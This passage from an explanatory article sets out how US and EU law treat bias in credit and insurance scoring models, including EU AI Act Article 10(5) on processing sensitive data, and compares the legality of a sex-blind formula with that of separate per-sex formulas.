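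That suggestion is closer to the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend than to an importance score. An American notice to the woman with an income of £70,000 and 12 years of schooling could list only "education". She might learn from a European explanation that she would have got the loan with three more years of schooling or another £60,000. If the bank also varied her recorded sex, she would learn that a man with her file would have got the loan. But the judgment doesn't specify which data a company must vary, so the bank might mention schooling and leave out sex.

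Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, deals with the data that companies need to check for bias across all their applicants. It covers high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. The companies that develop these systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to detect and correct bias. This must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The companies must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. (Sex and age don't count as sensitive data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.)

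In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, and requiring only that the processing be necessary. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement that restored the stricter test and postponed the duties for credit scoring and similar systems to December 2027. The permission helps anyone who wants to measure outcomes or compare importance scores across groups, but neither version specifies how to measure bias or how much is allowed.

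### Two models under each law

Suppose a company can choose between two models. The first scores everyone with one formula that ignores sex, and it gives a favourable decision to 84% of men and 16% of women. The second uses a separate formula for each sex, like our first bank, and gives favourable decisions to men and women at the same rate.

| Law | One formula, unequal results | Separate formulas, equal results |
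|---|---|---|
| US hiring | The employer must show that the score is job-related and necessary | Unlawful |
| US credit, under the 2026 federal rule | Lawful unless a feature is an intentional proxy | Unlawful |
| US mortgages | The lender may also have to justify the gap under housing law | Unlawful |
| California car insurance | Proposition 103 allows it if the factors have the right order of importance | Unlawful since 2019 |
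| EU credit and insurance | The company must justify the features that cause the gap | Unlawful where someone fares worse because of their sex |

Equal results are no defence for the second model, because a woman it refuses can point to a man with the same file whom it accepted. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence even for a neutral test in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones overall, but Black workers excluded by a written exam could still sue over it.

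The first model's legality depends mostly on whether the company can justify its features, and it may not have to for American loans other than mortgages. A company could also use a single formula that ignores sex but produces different feature-importance scores for matched men and women. None of these laws prohibits that difference in itself, so the equal-importance rule currently has legal force only where the difference is evidence of something else, such as a hidden use of sex or an intentional proxy.
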